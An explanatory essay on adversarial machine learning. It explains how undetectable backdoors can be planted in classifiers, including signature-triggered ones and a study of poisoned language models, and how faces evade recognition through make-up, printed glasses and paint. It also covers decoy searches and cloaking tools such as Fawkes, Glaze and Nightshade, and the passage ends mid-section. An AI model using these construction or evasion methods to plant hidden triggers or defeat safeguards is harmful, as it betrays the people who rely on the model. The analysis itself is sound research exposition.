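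A customer can run a test like this cheaply and without the provider's cooperation. But the customer needs a reference copy, which is rarely available for a closed model, and a detectable difference may have an innocent cause. The test also covers only the kinds of prompt that the customer thinks to send, and someone who hides a backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary prompts do not contain. For this reason, Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioural tests alone inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors.

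### A backdoor that no tester can find

More testing would not necessarily help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that outsources its loan classifier to a dishonest company called Snoogle. The classifier is accurate on the bank's own test data. But Snoogle also runs a "profile-cleaning" business that tells customers how to guarantee approval by changing a few insignificant digits in their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested.

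The construction uses a digital signature scheme, the same tool that protects model files. It works as follows:

1. Snoogle trains an honest classifier h. It also generates a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures.
2. It treats every input as having two parts, a message m and some leftover digits z that hardly affect the meaning of the input.
3. It adds a second component to the classifier, which uses the public key to check whether z is a valid signature of m. If it is not, which is practically always the case, the classifier returns h's answer. If it is, the component takes over and returns whatever answer Snoogle wants.
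4. To activate the backdoor for a customer, Snoogle signs m with the secret key and replaces z with the signature.

If a tester at the bank found an input on which the altered classifier disagreed with h, that input would contain a valid signature, so the tester would have forged one without the secret key. Because the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm can do this. An efficient algorithm is roughly one whose running time doesn't grow too fast with the size of the problem. The bank therefore can't tell the altered classifier from the honest one by submitting queries, however many it has time for, and it will measure the same accuracy for both.

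The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them. The construction works for any classifier. A customer who sees other people's cleaned profiles still cannot work out how to clean a new one.

An engineer who reads the model's code might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. She still could not find an input that triggers it, but she would know something was wrong, so a bank would naturally ask for the weights.

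### When the weights are visible

For some simple models, access to the weights does not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with one hidden layer:

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Each vector gᵢ defines a direction in the data, and ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ measures how far the input x extends along it. The trainer draws the gᵢ at random from a bell-shaped distribution and then trains only the output weights wᵢ.

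Snoogle draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution that has a regular pattern along one secret direction. It activates the backdoor by adding a small secret vector to the input. Because of the pattern, the vector shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The sum therefore changes sign too, which turns a refusal into an approval.

Detecting the backdoor requires telling the patterned vectors from truly random ones. This is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve these problems efficiently. If they are right, no efficient tester can detect the backdoor, even with the complete weights and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another kind of network with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption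 about which problems are hard to solve.

This weakens the case for proofs of training, because Snoogle can run the prescribed algorithm faithfully on the bank's own data and tamper only with the random numbers. A proof that every step was correct would be true, but the model would still have a backdoor. The bank could supply the random numbers itself, demand a proof that Snoogle drew them properly, or have several servers generate them jointly. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, these measures help a client who rents computing power to run a standard algorithm. A bank that also relies on the provider to design the training is much harder to protect.

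The result for visible weights covers only shallow networks with a random first layer, whereas developers normally train every layer, and Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. This backdoor is also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) describes the 2022 cases as restricted and, as its title indicates, extends the idea to larger families of models.

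### Who could plant one?

Unlike most people whose data a model uses, Snoogle controls the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a preprint from October, suggests that this control matters a great deal. It considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. The attacker wants the model to learn a rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs, without defenders being able to work out the rule.

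Kaneko proves that an attacker cannot use labelled examples to teach a model a backdoor rule and also make that rule too hard for a defender to learn. If training on labelled examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can recover it by running the same procedure. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule, the model will not learn it either, and there will be no backdoor.

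He tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker and the defender improved together as they got more examples. With the cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

In practice, the theorem's weakest assumption is that the defender has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. Someone has to collect these, perhaps by investigating an attack, and access to the weights does not supply them. The theorem covers recovering the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists, and it excludes attackers who carefully optimise the poisoned inputs. Within those limits, it indicates that only attackers who control the weights or the randomness of training can get the strongest guarantees of secrecy. Someone who can only mislabel photographs on the internet can still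 do harm, but cannot use a digital signature to hide a backdoor.

### Removing what nobody can detect

A bank that cannot find a backdoor in a model might still try to disable any that exists by training the model a little further on trusted data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this can fail completely. A provider can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same outputs, but whose parameters do not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method.

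The paper also analyses smoothing, which adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This neutralises backdoors that need only small changes to the input. However, a provider who knows how much noise the bank will add can build a backdoor that uses larger changes.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, which it compares to washing one's hands. Washing removes germs that nobody can see, and does no harm if there were none. The approach starts from an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding whole numbers, which wraps round at some maximum as a clock does, gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To find x + y, one can choose a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each sum now involves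 random-looking numbers, so it does not matter if the program is wrong about x + y itself. All three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

The same can work for a learned model if the correct score is a simple enough function of the features. If that function is close to linear, as in the toy loan rule, one applicant's correct score can be estimated from the model's scores for other, randomly chosen cases. The provider may have corrupted the scores for a favoured customer and everyone who resembles him, but cannot corrupt the scores for typical cases without ruining the model's measured accuracy. Smoothing lacks this protection because it uses only the model's scores for inputs close to the suspicious one.

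Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results of this kind for cases where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. Their methods don't need access to the model's weights or assume that the provider is honest, but depend instead on assumptions about the correct answers. Nobody knows of a comparably simple form for faces or prose, where deep learning is most useful. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real systems.

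Banerjee and Aarne recommend that organisations plan for the possibility that a model is compromised. Organisations can monitor what the model does, restrict it to narrow tasks and run it in isolation. Banerjee and Aarne think inspecting the weights often reveals backdoors that questioning the model misses, although an adversary can design a backdoor to evade inspection. They consider all the main defences, from secure infrastructure to data audits, significantly underdeveloped.

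### An altered form passes every check

None of these checks would flag the applicant who pays down her credit card for a day, because she changes only her own form. A zero-knowledge proof would certify that the model computes a score of 62 from that form, but not that she should have scored 62. Villa and colleagues note that users, developers and regulators may disagree about what counts as a good output.

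| Check | Artefact integrity | Process integrity | Behavioural integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Match a file to a signed reference | No evidence about training | No evidence |
| Hardware attestation | Identifies the model a server has loaded | Covers what is running, but not its training | No evidence |
| Proof-of-learning | Links the final parameters to a log | Aims to cover training, but cheap forgeries pass | No evidence |
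| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tie a result to a committed model | Cover the stated computation, at high cost | No evidence |
| API comparison | Can reveal a swapped model | Can reveal that a provider serves something else | Shows similarity to a reference, which may itself be wrong |
| Backdoor removal without detection | No evidence | No evidence | Limits planted errors if the truth has a simple form |

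## How do people mislead a model at the moment it judges them?

The loan applicant who pays down her credit card for a day is solving an optimisation problem. She wants the cheapest change to her application that will turn a refusal into an approval. If x is her application, f is the bank's model and δ is the change, she needs to

minimise cost(δ), subject to f(x + δ) = approve and δ ∈ D

D is the set of changes she can make, which depends on how much of the input she controls. The cost may be money, time or the risk that somebody notices. Evasion has this form whether the input is a loan application, a face or a list of web searches.

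### The cheapest way to gain two points

In the toy loan model, the applicant scores 58 and needs two more points. The weight on the debt share is −80 and the weight on late payments is −10. If she could change both features freely, and measured a change by its straight-line length, the smallest sufficient change would be

δ = 2 × (−80, −10) / (80² + 10²) ≈ (−0.025, −0.003)

This moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so nearly all of the change falls on debt. It would also remove three thousandths of a late payment, which is impossible because late payments are counted in whole numbers. With that feature fixed, she has to cut her debt share by 2/80 = 0.025, from 0.4 to 0.375. On an income of £3,000 a month, that means £75 less in monthly repayments. Her actual cut, to 0.35, was twice as large as it needed to be.

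She may have an easier option. If her late payment is 23 months old, she can wait a month for it to drop out of the two-year window, and she will then score 68 without moving any money. This change is numerically 40 times as large as the other one. Norms such as ℓ2 measure how far an input moves, which can be a poor guide to how hard the change is for a person to make.

She also has to find out the weights. If the bank has an online calculator that shows scores, she can enter a debt share 0.01 higher, see the score fall by 0.8, and work out the weight. A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but anyone with its parameters can compute a gradient, which shows how a slight change to each pixel would affect the output. A program then uses the gradient to alter the pixels slightly towards the desired output, computes it again and repeats. People without the parameters can query the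 system many times, or design the change against a model of their own and hope that it also works on the target. *FACESEC*, a test of five face recognition systems, found that someone without the parameters gains much more from knowing the target's architecture than from knowing its training data.

### Make-up against a face detector

Face recognition usually takes two steps. A detector finds the faces in a picture, then a recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers and compares that list with those on file. A disguise that hides a face from the detector also prevents recognition, because the recogniser never receives the face.

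*CV Dazzle*, a project the artist Adam Harvey began as a master's thesis in 2010, attacked the first step with hairstyles and make-up. It targeted the Viola–Jones face detector, the standard one at the time. The detector checks each part of a picture in 20 to 25 stages, which test for patterns of light and dark such as dark eye sockets on either side of a paler nose. A face has to pass every stage, so a disguise works if it makes the face fail any one of them. The people Harvey styled wore hair across the bridge of the nose and patches of make-up that reversed the expected shading.

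Harvey tried five of these looks against four versions of the Viola–Jones detector, which missed the face in 19 of the 20 combinations. He ran these tests himself on still photographs, with the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and he warns that other lighting would change the results. Security systems dropped Viola–Jones between about 2013 and 2016, and Harvey has advised people not to use the five looks since then. He designed two more in 2020 for neural networks, but his published results cover only the first five. His 2015 fabric pattern, *HyperFace*, took the reverse approach and showed the same detector many false faces. He never sold it, because its value as camouflage was temporary.

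Some people wear the make-up as a protest, which can succeed even if cameras recognise them. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (Smart, 2021) describes the Dazzle Club, whose members walk through London with painted faces to protest against police use of face recognition.

### Printed glasses

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues attacked the recogniser instead, and wanted a disguise that bystanders would not notice. They first let a program alter any pixel of a face in a digital photograph, and an average change of 1.7 units per pixel was enough to fool the network. No one could have worn such a small change, because printing and scanning a pattern introduced a larger average error of 22.9 units.

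They therefore confined the pattern to the front of a pair of spectacles, about 6 per cent of the image, and added the limits of cameras and printers to the problem. To hide a wearer whose correct identity is c, the program looks for the pattern r that minimises

−Σ loss(f(x + r), c) + κ₁ × TV(r) + κ₂ × NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern works for more than one pose. The loss is high when the network gets the identity wrong, and the minus sign makes the program increase it. TV penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because cameras do not capture them well. NPS penalises colours that the printer cannot produce, and κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these two penalties. At every step the program also shifted and tilted the frames slightly, because real glasses slip. The calculation could take more than four hours on a laptop, and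 printing a pair cost about 22 cents.

Three of the researchers wore the glasses in front of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The second network misidentified all three wearers in every photograph. The first misidentified them in 100, 97 and 80 per cent of photographs. The man with the lowest figure needed larger frames. He had never fooled the network with the ordinary ones, probably because he was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training pictures. Passing for a chosen person was harder. One man passed for the actress Milla Jovovich in 88 per cent of his photographs, but another passed for the actor Clive Owen in only 16 per cent.

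These figures come from three people who stood at a fixed distance from a camera, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. The attackers also knew every parameter of the networks. Sharif and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Face++, without knowing its parameters. All four impersonations they attempted succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each, but they added the glasses to digital images rather than printing them. The experiment established that a wearable pattern can mislead a good recogniser, but it is weak evidence that one would work against a camera in the street.

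A patch can also hide a whole person. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a printed patch to make a person detector miss whoever carries it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that researchers often test such patches unsystematically in the physical world and report isolated successes. Its own tests include a black panel and a panel of random noise. These controls matter because any board held in front of the body hides part of it, whatever its pattern.

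### Painted faces in 2026

In *Adversarial Camouflage*, the most informative recent test, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) designed face paint that people could apply without special equipment. They optimised only the width, angle and colours of stripes or chevrons, and looked for one pattern that would work on every face and against models they had not designed it for. Painting it took five to ten minutes.

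They first ran a simulation, using an image generator to add the patterns to existing photographs. The best pattern cut the average accuracy of ten recognisers to 26 per cent. They then took 1,120 photographs of 20 people with and without painted faces. In these photographs, average accuracy with the same pattern was 80 per cent. The table shows accuracy for three of the ten models and the average. Accuracy is the percentage of comparisons in which a model correctly matched two photographs of the same person.

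| Model | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimised pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (VGGFace2 version) | 99.5 | 90.8 | 48.7 |
| IResNet100 | 100 | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| TransFace | 100 | 97.1 | 90.7 |
| Average of all ten | 99.5 | 94.9 | 80.2 |

The optimised pattern has an effect that random paint does not, but someone who wears it past a system like TransFace should still expect the system to recognise her nine times out of ten. The gap between simulation and real faces resembles the one Wang and colleagues found for stickers on traffic signs, and is a good reason to distrust any success rate measured only on digital images.

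The conditions made it hard for the wearers to avoid recognition, because the lighting was good and each person's photographs all came from the same day. Several participants could not unlock their own phones while painted, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues attribute to the strict match that phones probably require. They suggest that the paint might work better against a search through a very large database, where many faces are nearly alike, but they did not test this or a camera network that a shop or a police force actually runs.

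Other designs may do better. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) claims that its printed patch is highly effective against a current recogniser, although its designers had no access to the internals of the model they optimised it against. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) reports that some designers now simulate the wearer's face in three dimensions, under changing light and viewpoints, before they make anything. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe textured, 3D-printed masks that can also get past checks for fake faces but have to fit the wearer precisely. They concede that covering the face is easier than using paint and hides people better, but they see the paint as a way to raise the cost of mass surveillance. The Luxembourg Army paid for their research, and they mention military uses as well as protests.

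When a disguise works, the operator loses an identification it wanted. The wearer spends time on the disguise and, if it is conspicuous, attracts attention. The disguise can also harm a stranger. Sharif and colleagues counted the glasses as a success whenever the network identified the wearer as somebody else, and they note that a person seeking privacy may not want someone else blamed for her actions. Smart mentions several wrongful arrests of Black men in the United States after false matches. Those errors did not involve glasses or make-up, but they indicate how much harm a false match can do.

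If the operator responds with stricter matching, the system may reject other legitimate users. At one setting, Sharif and colleagues' larger network accepted 92 per cent of genuine photographs and wrongly accepted 0.4 per cent of other people's. When they raised the threshold until the network accepted no impostors, it also rejected more than half of the genuine photographs.

### Invented searches and automatic clicks

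A web user cannot hide her searches from the search engine, but she can add fake ones. In 2006 the computer scientist Daniel Howe and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum released TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends fake searches in the background. In the optimisation problem, D contains only additions. The search engine still logs the real searches, and their protection depends on how well the fake ones imitate them.

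Suppose a user makes 20 real searches in a day and the extension adds 180 decoys. A search picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being real. But if the search engine trains a classifier that keeps 90 per cent of the real searches and mistakes only 5 per cent of the decoys for real, it is left with 18 real searches and 9 decoys, so two thirds of what remains is real. Adding nine decoys for every real search therefore gives little protection if the decoys are easy to recognise. In 2010 the computer scientists Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena showed that TrackMeNot had this weakness. Given a short history of a user's earlier searches, standard classifiers could separate many of the real queries from the invented ones.

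Howe and Nissenbaum later worked with the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv on AdNauseam, which hides advertisements from the user and clicks on all of them. A profile of someone who clicks on everything reveals little about what she likes. The clicks also make the advertising network's data less valuable, though Kulynych and colleagues think nobody would notice this effect unless enough people used the tool.

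The critical mass could be fairly small, because people rarely click on advertisements. Suppose an advertiser pays 50 cents a click and 1 per cent of views lead to a click. Ten thousand views then produce 100 clicks and a bill of $50. If 1 per cent of those views come from browsers running AdNauseam, those browsers add 100 false clicks to about 99 genuine ones, and the bill nearly doubles while sales stay the same. This assumes that the network charges for every click, but advertising networks filter out clicks that look automatic, and an extension that clicks on everything produces an unusual pattern.

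If the filter fails, the advertiser is the first to lose money, and it might be a small shop that has never tracked anyone. The network may even collect more in fees until advertisers lose confidence in it. If the filter works, the advertiser owes nothing for the filtered clicks, and the network bears the cost of running the filter. TrackMeNot burdens the search engine instead, which has to answer queries that nobody made. The measurements don't settle the moral question of whether a user may impose these burdens on others.

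In January 2017 Google removed AdNauseam from its Chrome Web Store. The developers reported that Google cited a rule that an extension must have a single purpose, and they disputed that AdNauseam broke it. Google also runs one of the advertising networks whose ads the extension clicks. If decoys work only when enough people use them, a company that runs both the store and an ad network can weaken them by making the software harder to get, without having to detect any false clicks.

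### Changing a system from outside

Kulynych and colleagues offer a general defence of such methods, which they call protective optimisation technologies. A provider chooses its system's parameters to serve its own goals. It may also try to serve the public, but it has to rely on its own estimate of what benefits people. Let θ* be the parameters it chooses with that estimate and θ° the ones it would choose if it knew the true benefit B. The harm to the public is then the shortfall

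ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°)

For a simple class of goals, Kulynych and colleagues calculate that this shortfall grows roughly with the square of the provider's error. A company that knows its customers well may know nothing about their neighbors, and it may have no reason to find out. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that these neighbors, who know what the system does to them, should have tools to change its inputs without waiting for the provider to cooperate.

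An evader optimises the inputs as if the model were fixed, whereas people who use a protective technology look for a low-effort change that will still benefit them after the provider has adjusted its parameters in response. Uber drivers have done something like this without any mathematics, by switching off their apps together so that the company's software raises fares at passengers' expense.

### Slowing down a town

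The plan to keep Waze's drivers out of Leonia was part of an experiment that also covered Lieusaint in France and Fremont in California. Kulynych and colleagues represented each town as a network of street segments, 661 of them in Leonia, with an estimated driving time for each. They did not know how Waze chooses routes, so they assumed it sends drivers through the town whenever that is faster than the highway.

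To keep drivers on the highway, the town needs every route through town to take at least as long as the highway, while altering as little road as it can. Suppose the highway takes 5 minutes, and two routes through town take 4 and 4.5 minutes. If the town adds a minute only to the first, drivers will switch to the second. Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path interdiction, and standard software can solve it for a whole town.

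If Leonia could slow each street by at most 25 per cent, the highway speed at which Waze starts diverting drivers would fall from 31 miles an hour to 26, less than half the effect of a 75 per cent slowdown. In Lieusaint, a 75 per cent slowdown would lower the threshold from 16 miles an hour to about 10. These results come from a computer model, and no town changed a street to test them. If highway traffic stops, the route through town becomes faster whatever the town does.

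Residents' own trips also take longer, and this delay was greater in Lieusaint than in Leonia. Other drivers lose a short cut, and Kulynych and colleagues expect some of the traffic to move to other towns. In the model, a plan succeeds if no through traffic enters the town and fails otherwise, so the effects on these drivers and towns don't count. Kulynych and colleagues criticise providers for leaving outsiders out of their calculations, but this plan leaves some out too, and a neighbouring town would have the same complaint about it that Leonia has about Waze.

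### Ten loans

In the credit experiment, a group takes out and repays extra loans to help applicants with little money in the bank whom the model wrongly refuses. This changes the training data, so it is poisoning rather than evasion. Software that Kulynych and colleagues released with the paper also includes an evasion version, which they left out of the paper.

Kulynych and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 German loan records, 70 per cent of which ended in repayment. They trained a simple model on 800 records, and it correctly predicted the outcome of 75.5 per cent of the other 200. To choose the loans, they took each application that the group could make and the bank would accept, added it to the training data as a repaid loan, and retrained the model. They ranked the applications by how much each reduced errors for the poorer applicants, with a penalty for changing decisions about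 everyone else, and chose the highest-ranked ones.

With ten added loans, or 1.25 per cent of the training data, the retrained model wrongly refused nine fewer people in the target group. It wrongly refused only seven fewer when other customers also took out loans before the retraining. On average, wrongful refusals did not increase for anyone else. But the model also approved more people in the target group who would default, and this effect grew sharply from the seventh added loan onwards.

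The bank bears that loss at first. It might respond by changing its model, which could hurt later applicants, including those the group wanted to help. The borrowers may also lose. Lenders that price by risk charge poorer customers more, and Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that a loan on such terms can leave a person worse off in the long run. The plan also requires a group that can guess the bank's training data, includes people with suitable backgrounds, and has enough money to take out loans and pay the interest.

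People harmed by a credit model are unlikely to have all of this. In a review of Kulynych and colleagues, the technologist Adrian Colyer agrees that the problem is real but doubts the remedy, because users are hard to organise and would probably lose an arms race with a large company. Kulynych and colleagues share his worry about an arms race. They expect whoever has the most knowledge and resources to build the most effective tools, which could leave the people who most need protection with no influence on the system.

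## How do people alter data that models are trained on, and does it protect them?

Someone who wears printed glasses past a camera controls the picture that the model will judge. People rarely have that control, because stalkers, shops and police forces take their own photographs. But people control many of the pictures that face recognition companies use to train their models. Clearview AI, an American company, collected more than 3 billion photographs from the web without the knowledge of the people in them. If those people had altered their pictures before posting them, Clearview's model might have learned the wrong faces. Altering pictures for this purpose is poisoning, like the ten extra loans that a group could take out and repay to change a bank's model, except that the loans would be true records.

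### Cloaking a face

Cloaking means altering your images or other works before publishing them, so that a model learns the wrong features from them. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes a free program of the same name that cloaks images of faces.

The program targets the feature extractor, g, the part of a recogniser that turns a face into a list of numbers called features. A simple system gives a new photograph the name stored with the closest features on file.

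For a user called Alice, cloaking works as follows:

1. The program picks another person, T, whose features are very different from Alice's. T does not have to be in the company's database.
2. For each photograph x of Alice, the program takes a photograph x_T of T and looks for the change δ that will

   minimise distance(g(x + δ), g(x_T)), subject to visible change(δ) < ρ

3. Alice posts the altered photographs under her own name.
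4. The company collects them and learns to associate her name with features close to T's.
5. A street camera takes an ordinary picture of Alice. Its features are far from those the company has stored under her name, so the system returns somebody else's.

The limit ρ applies to DSSIM, a measure that compares the local structure of two images. Shan and colleagues kept DSSIM below 0.007, a change they describe as imperceptible. The program aims at T instead of pushing Alice's features as far as possible from their true position, because this makes the search faster and avoids extreme values that a company could spot. Each photograph also gets its own cloak, which makes the cloaks harder to find and remove.

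Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recogniser uses only two features. Alice's face gives (1, 1), and the cloak moves her posted photographs to (7, 6). The company also has a photograph of Bob at (3, 2). When the street camera photographs Alice at (1, 1), Bob's photograph is 2.2 units away and her own are 7.8 units away, so the system identifies her as Bob. But if a friend has posted one unaltered photograph of Alice at (1, 2), that photograph is 1 unit away, and the system recognises her.

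Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks protected users from recognition at least 95 per cent of the time, however the company trained its model. They also uploaded cloaked photographs of themselves to commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++, and none of the three then recognised them in unaltered pictures. If half of a user's training pictures were unaltered, protection could still exceed 80 per cent, but only if the user also invented a second identity. She posts pictures under another name, altered so that their features resemble her real ones, and the model is then more likely to identify her by that name than by her own.

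They acknowledged that the main practical difficulty is that friends, employers and newspapers also post pictures of people. They advised users to remove their name tags from other people's photographs and, where the law allows, to ask websites to take pictures down. They also assumed that the company wants to track many people and will not put special effort into any one of them.

### Cloaks against later recognisers

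Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking cannot protect people because they must choose the cloak before the operator settles on a model, whereas someone wearing a disguise can choose it afterwards. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the person who posted it cannot change that copy, and the company can train on it for years using whatever methods it likes.

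Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. For each of 20 celebrities in turn, they cloaked all the training pictures of that person and tried to recognise the person in unaltered pictures. Besides Fawkes, they used LowKey, a similar tool that another group put online in January 2021. When the training pictures were cloaked, a standard recogniser called WebFace got 55 to 77 per cent of the unaltered pictures wrong, depending on the tool, compared with 8 per cent for people without cloaks.

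A company that knows about the tools can adapt to them. Fawkes and LowKey must be public for ordinary people to use them, so the company can run them too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked pictures of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to give similar features to the original and cloaked versions. After that, people who cloaked their pictures were no harder to recognise than anyone else. They also trained a detector that found 99.8 per cent of cloaked pictures, and 99.8 per cent of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that the police might take an interest in people whose pictures are found to be cloaked.

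A company can also defeat the cloaks without knowing about them, by switching to better recognisers when they appear. The table shows which tools misled four recognisers that had not been designed to resist them. CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, had no known use in face recognition, but the researchers trained it further on faces to test a newer kind of model.

| Tool | WebFace | Celeb1M | MagFace (March 2021) | CLIP, adapted to faces (January 2021) |
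|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | Misled | Not misled | Not misled | Not misled |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Misled | Misled | Not misled | Not misled |
| LowKey (January 2021) | Misled | Misled | Misled | Not misled |

The developers of Fawkes designed its version 1.0 update to work against the recogniser Celeb1M, which then got every picture wrong. But MagFace had come out a month earlier, so the update was already out of date when it appeared. It also did little for people who had used the earlier version. When half of someone's pictures had the old cloak and half had the new one, Celeb1M got only 6 per cent of new pictures of that person wrong.

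A company might hesitate to use a more robust recogniser if it were less accurate for people who hadn't altered their pictures. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by running the most accurate model first and switching to the robust one only when the first had low confidence in its result. Fewer than 2 per cent of unaltered pictures needed both models, and overall accuracy did not fall.

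The experiments used tidy collections of celebrity photographs and cloaked one person at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice. The next recogniser is also not guaranteed to resist a given cloak, and CLIP is vulnerable to cloaks designed for it. But the company needs only one model that works on the pictures it already has, so a cloak has to work against every model the company might try. A tool that used a different secret for each user might stop companies from adapting, but nobody had designed one, and it would still fail against a company that waits.

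Most people also have unaltered photographs online. A company could train only on pictures from before the first cloaking tools and match new pictures to them, because a recogniser trained on someone's face at 20 can reliably recognise it at 30. A child whose parents have never posted a picture of her avoids this problem, but her cloaks would still have to work on later models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need laws against invasive face recognition rather than better cloaks.

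### Photographs with nothing to learn

Fawkes teaches a model something false about one person. Unlearnable examples, which the computer scientist Hanxun Huang and others proposed in 2021, aim to leave it with nothing useful to learn. In ordinary training only the parameters θ change to reduce the error, but here the person who releases the pictures also chooses small changes δᵢ that reduce it:

minimise over θ and δ: Σ loss(h(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

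Training changes a model mainly where it makes errors. If the added noise is enough to identify the pictures as Alice's, the model can get every training example right by using the noise, and training does little to teach it her face. The model then fails to recognize her in ordinary pictures, which don't contain the noise.

*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) does the reverse, using a recogniser that has already been trained to alter each picture so that the recogniser sees a different person, while keeping the correct name on it. A new model trained on these pictures learns to associate the name with someone else's features. In a test on faces, no pixel changed by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and the new model recognised the protected people 8 per cent of the time, half as often as with unlearnable examples. This fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that models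 rely on patterns that predict the label well but mean nothing to people.

These methods have the same weakness as cloaks. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective changes to images, reports that turning pictures grey was enough to weaken early unlearnable examples. Compressing the pictures can also make them usable again. The noise does less damage when a developer starts from a model already trained on many images, because that model has less to learn from each new picture.

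### Hiding an artist's style

Artists face a related problem with image generators. A forger can train a public model such as Stable Diffusion further on a few of an artist's pictures (fine-tuning), then use it to make new pictures in her style for customers who might otherwise have paid her.

Glaze, which several of the researchers behind Fawkes released in 2023, applies the idea of cloaking to style. Generators like Stable Diffusion use an encoder to compress each picture into a shorter list of numbers, and they learn mostly from these lists. Glaze slightly changes a picture so that its list resembles that of a picture in another style. For example, people still see a charcoal sketch, while the model learns from something closer to an oil painting. A forger who fine-tunes a model on such pictures should get the wrong style when he asks for the artist's.

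Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists. They assumed that the forger could find only protected pictures. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures, then generated images for ten prompts. They did the same with unprotected pictures and asked five online workers to compare each pair of results, once for quality and once for style.

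The success rate is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the image that came from protected art. At 50 per cent, protection makes no difference to the forger, and perfect protection would bring the rate close to zero. Results published by Glaze's developers imply a rate of at most 10 per cent. Hönig and colleagues got 30 per cent without trying to remove the protection, just by using a different, widely available fine-tuning program. Artists cannot prevent forgers from doing the same.

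In Noisy Upscaling, the most effective removal method, the forger adds random noise to the protected picture and then runs it through an upscaler, a model that turns noisy, low-quality pictures into clean, sharp ones. The upscaler removes much of the cloak along with the noise. The median success rate was above 40 per cent for all three tools, and the method worked about equally well on historical and contemporary artists. Glaze's developers had tested upscaling and found that it did not work, but they had compressed the pictures first instead of adding noise.

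At a rate of 40 per cent, people still preferred the image from unprotected art about three times in five, so some protection remained. That protection disappeared for most artists when the forger tried four methods and kept the best result for each prompt. The comparison favours the forger, who gets four attempts against one, but a real forger could do the same. The judges were not artists, and most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary people's judgement still matters because they are potential customers.

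The protection also varied widely between artists. It was strongest for artists whose style the model could not copy well even from unprotected pictures, so some of the apparent protection had little to do with the tools. None of the tools lets an artist check how well it works for her.

Hönig and colleagues told the developers about their results before publishing them. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which targets the methods in the study. Hönig and colleagues accept this but reply that pictures already published stay vulnerable and that forgers can adapt again. An artist can upload a better-protected copy, but the old one may still be in an internet archive.

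### Spoiling a concept

Nightshade, from the same group as Glaze, is more aggressive and aims to corrupt the model itself. Suppose an artist alters pictures of dogs so that people still see dogs but the features a model extracts resemble those of cats, then posts them with captions that mention dogs. An image generator that trains on enough of these pictures will start to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. Nightshade's developers reported in 2024 that fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt a chosen prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, and that the damage spread to related prompts.

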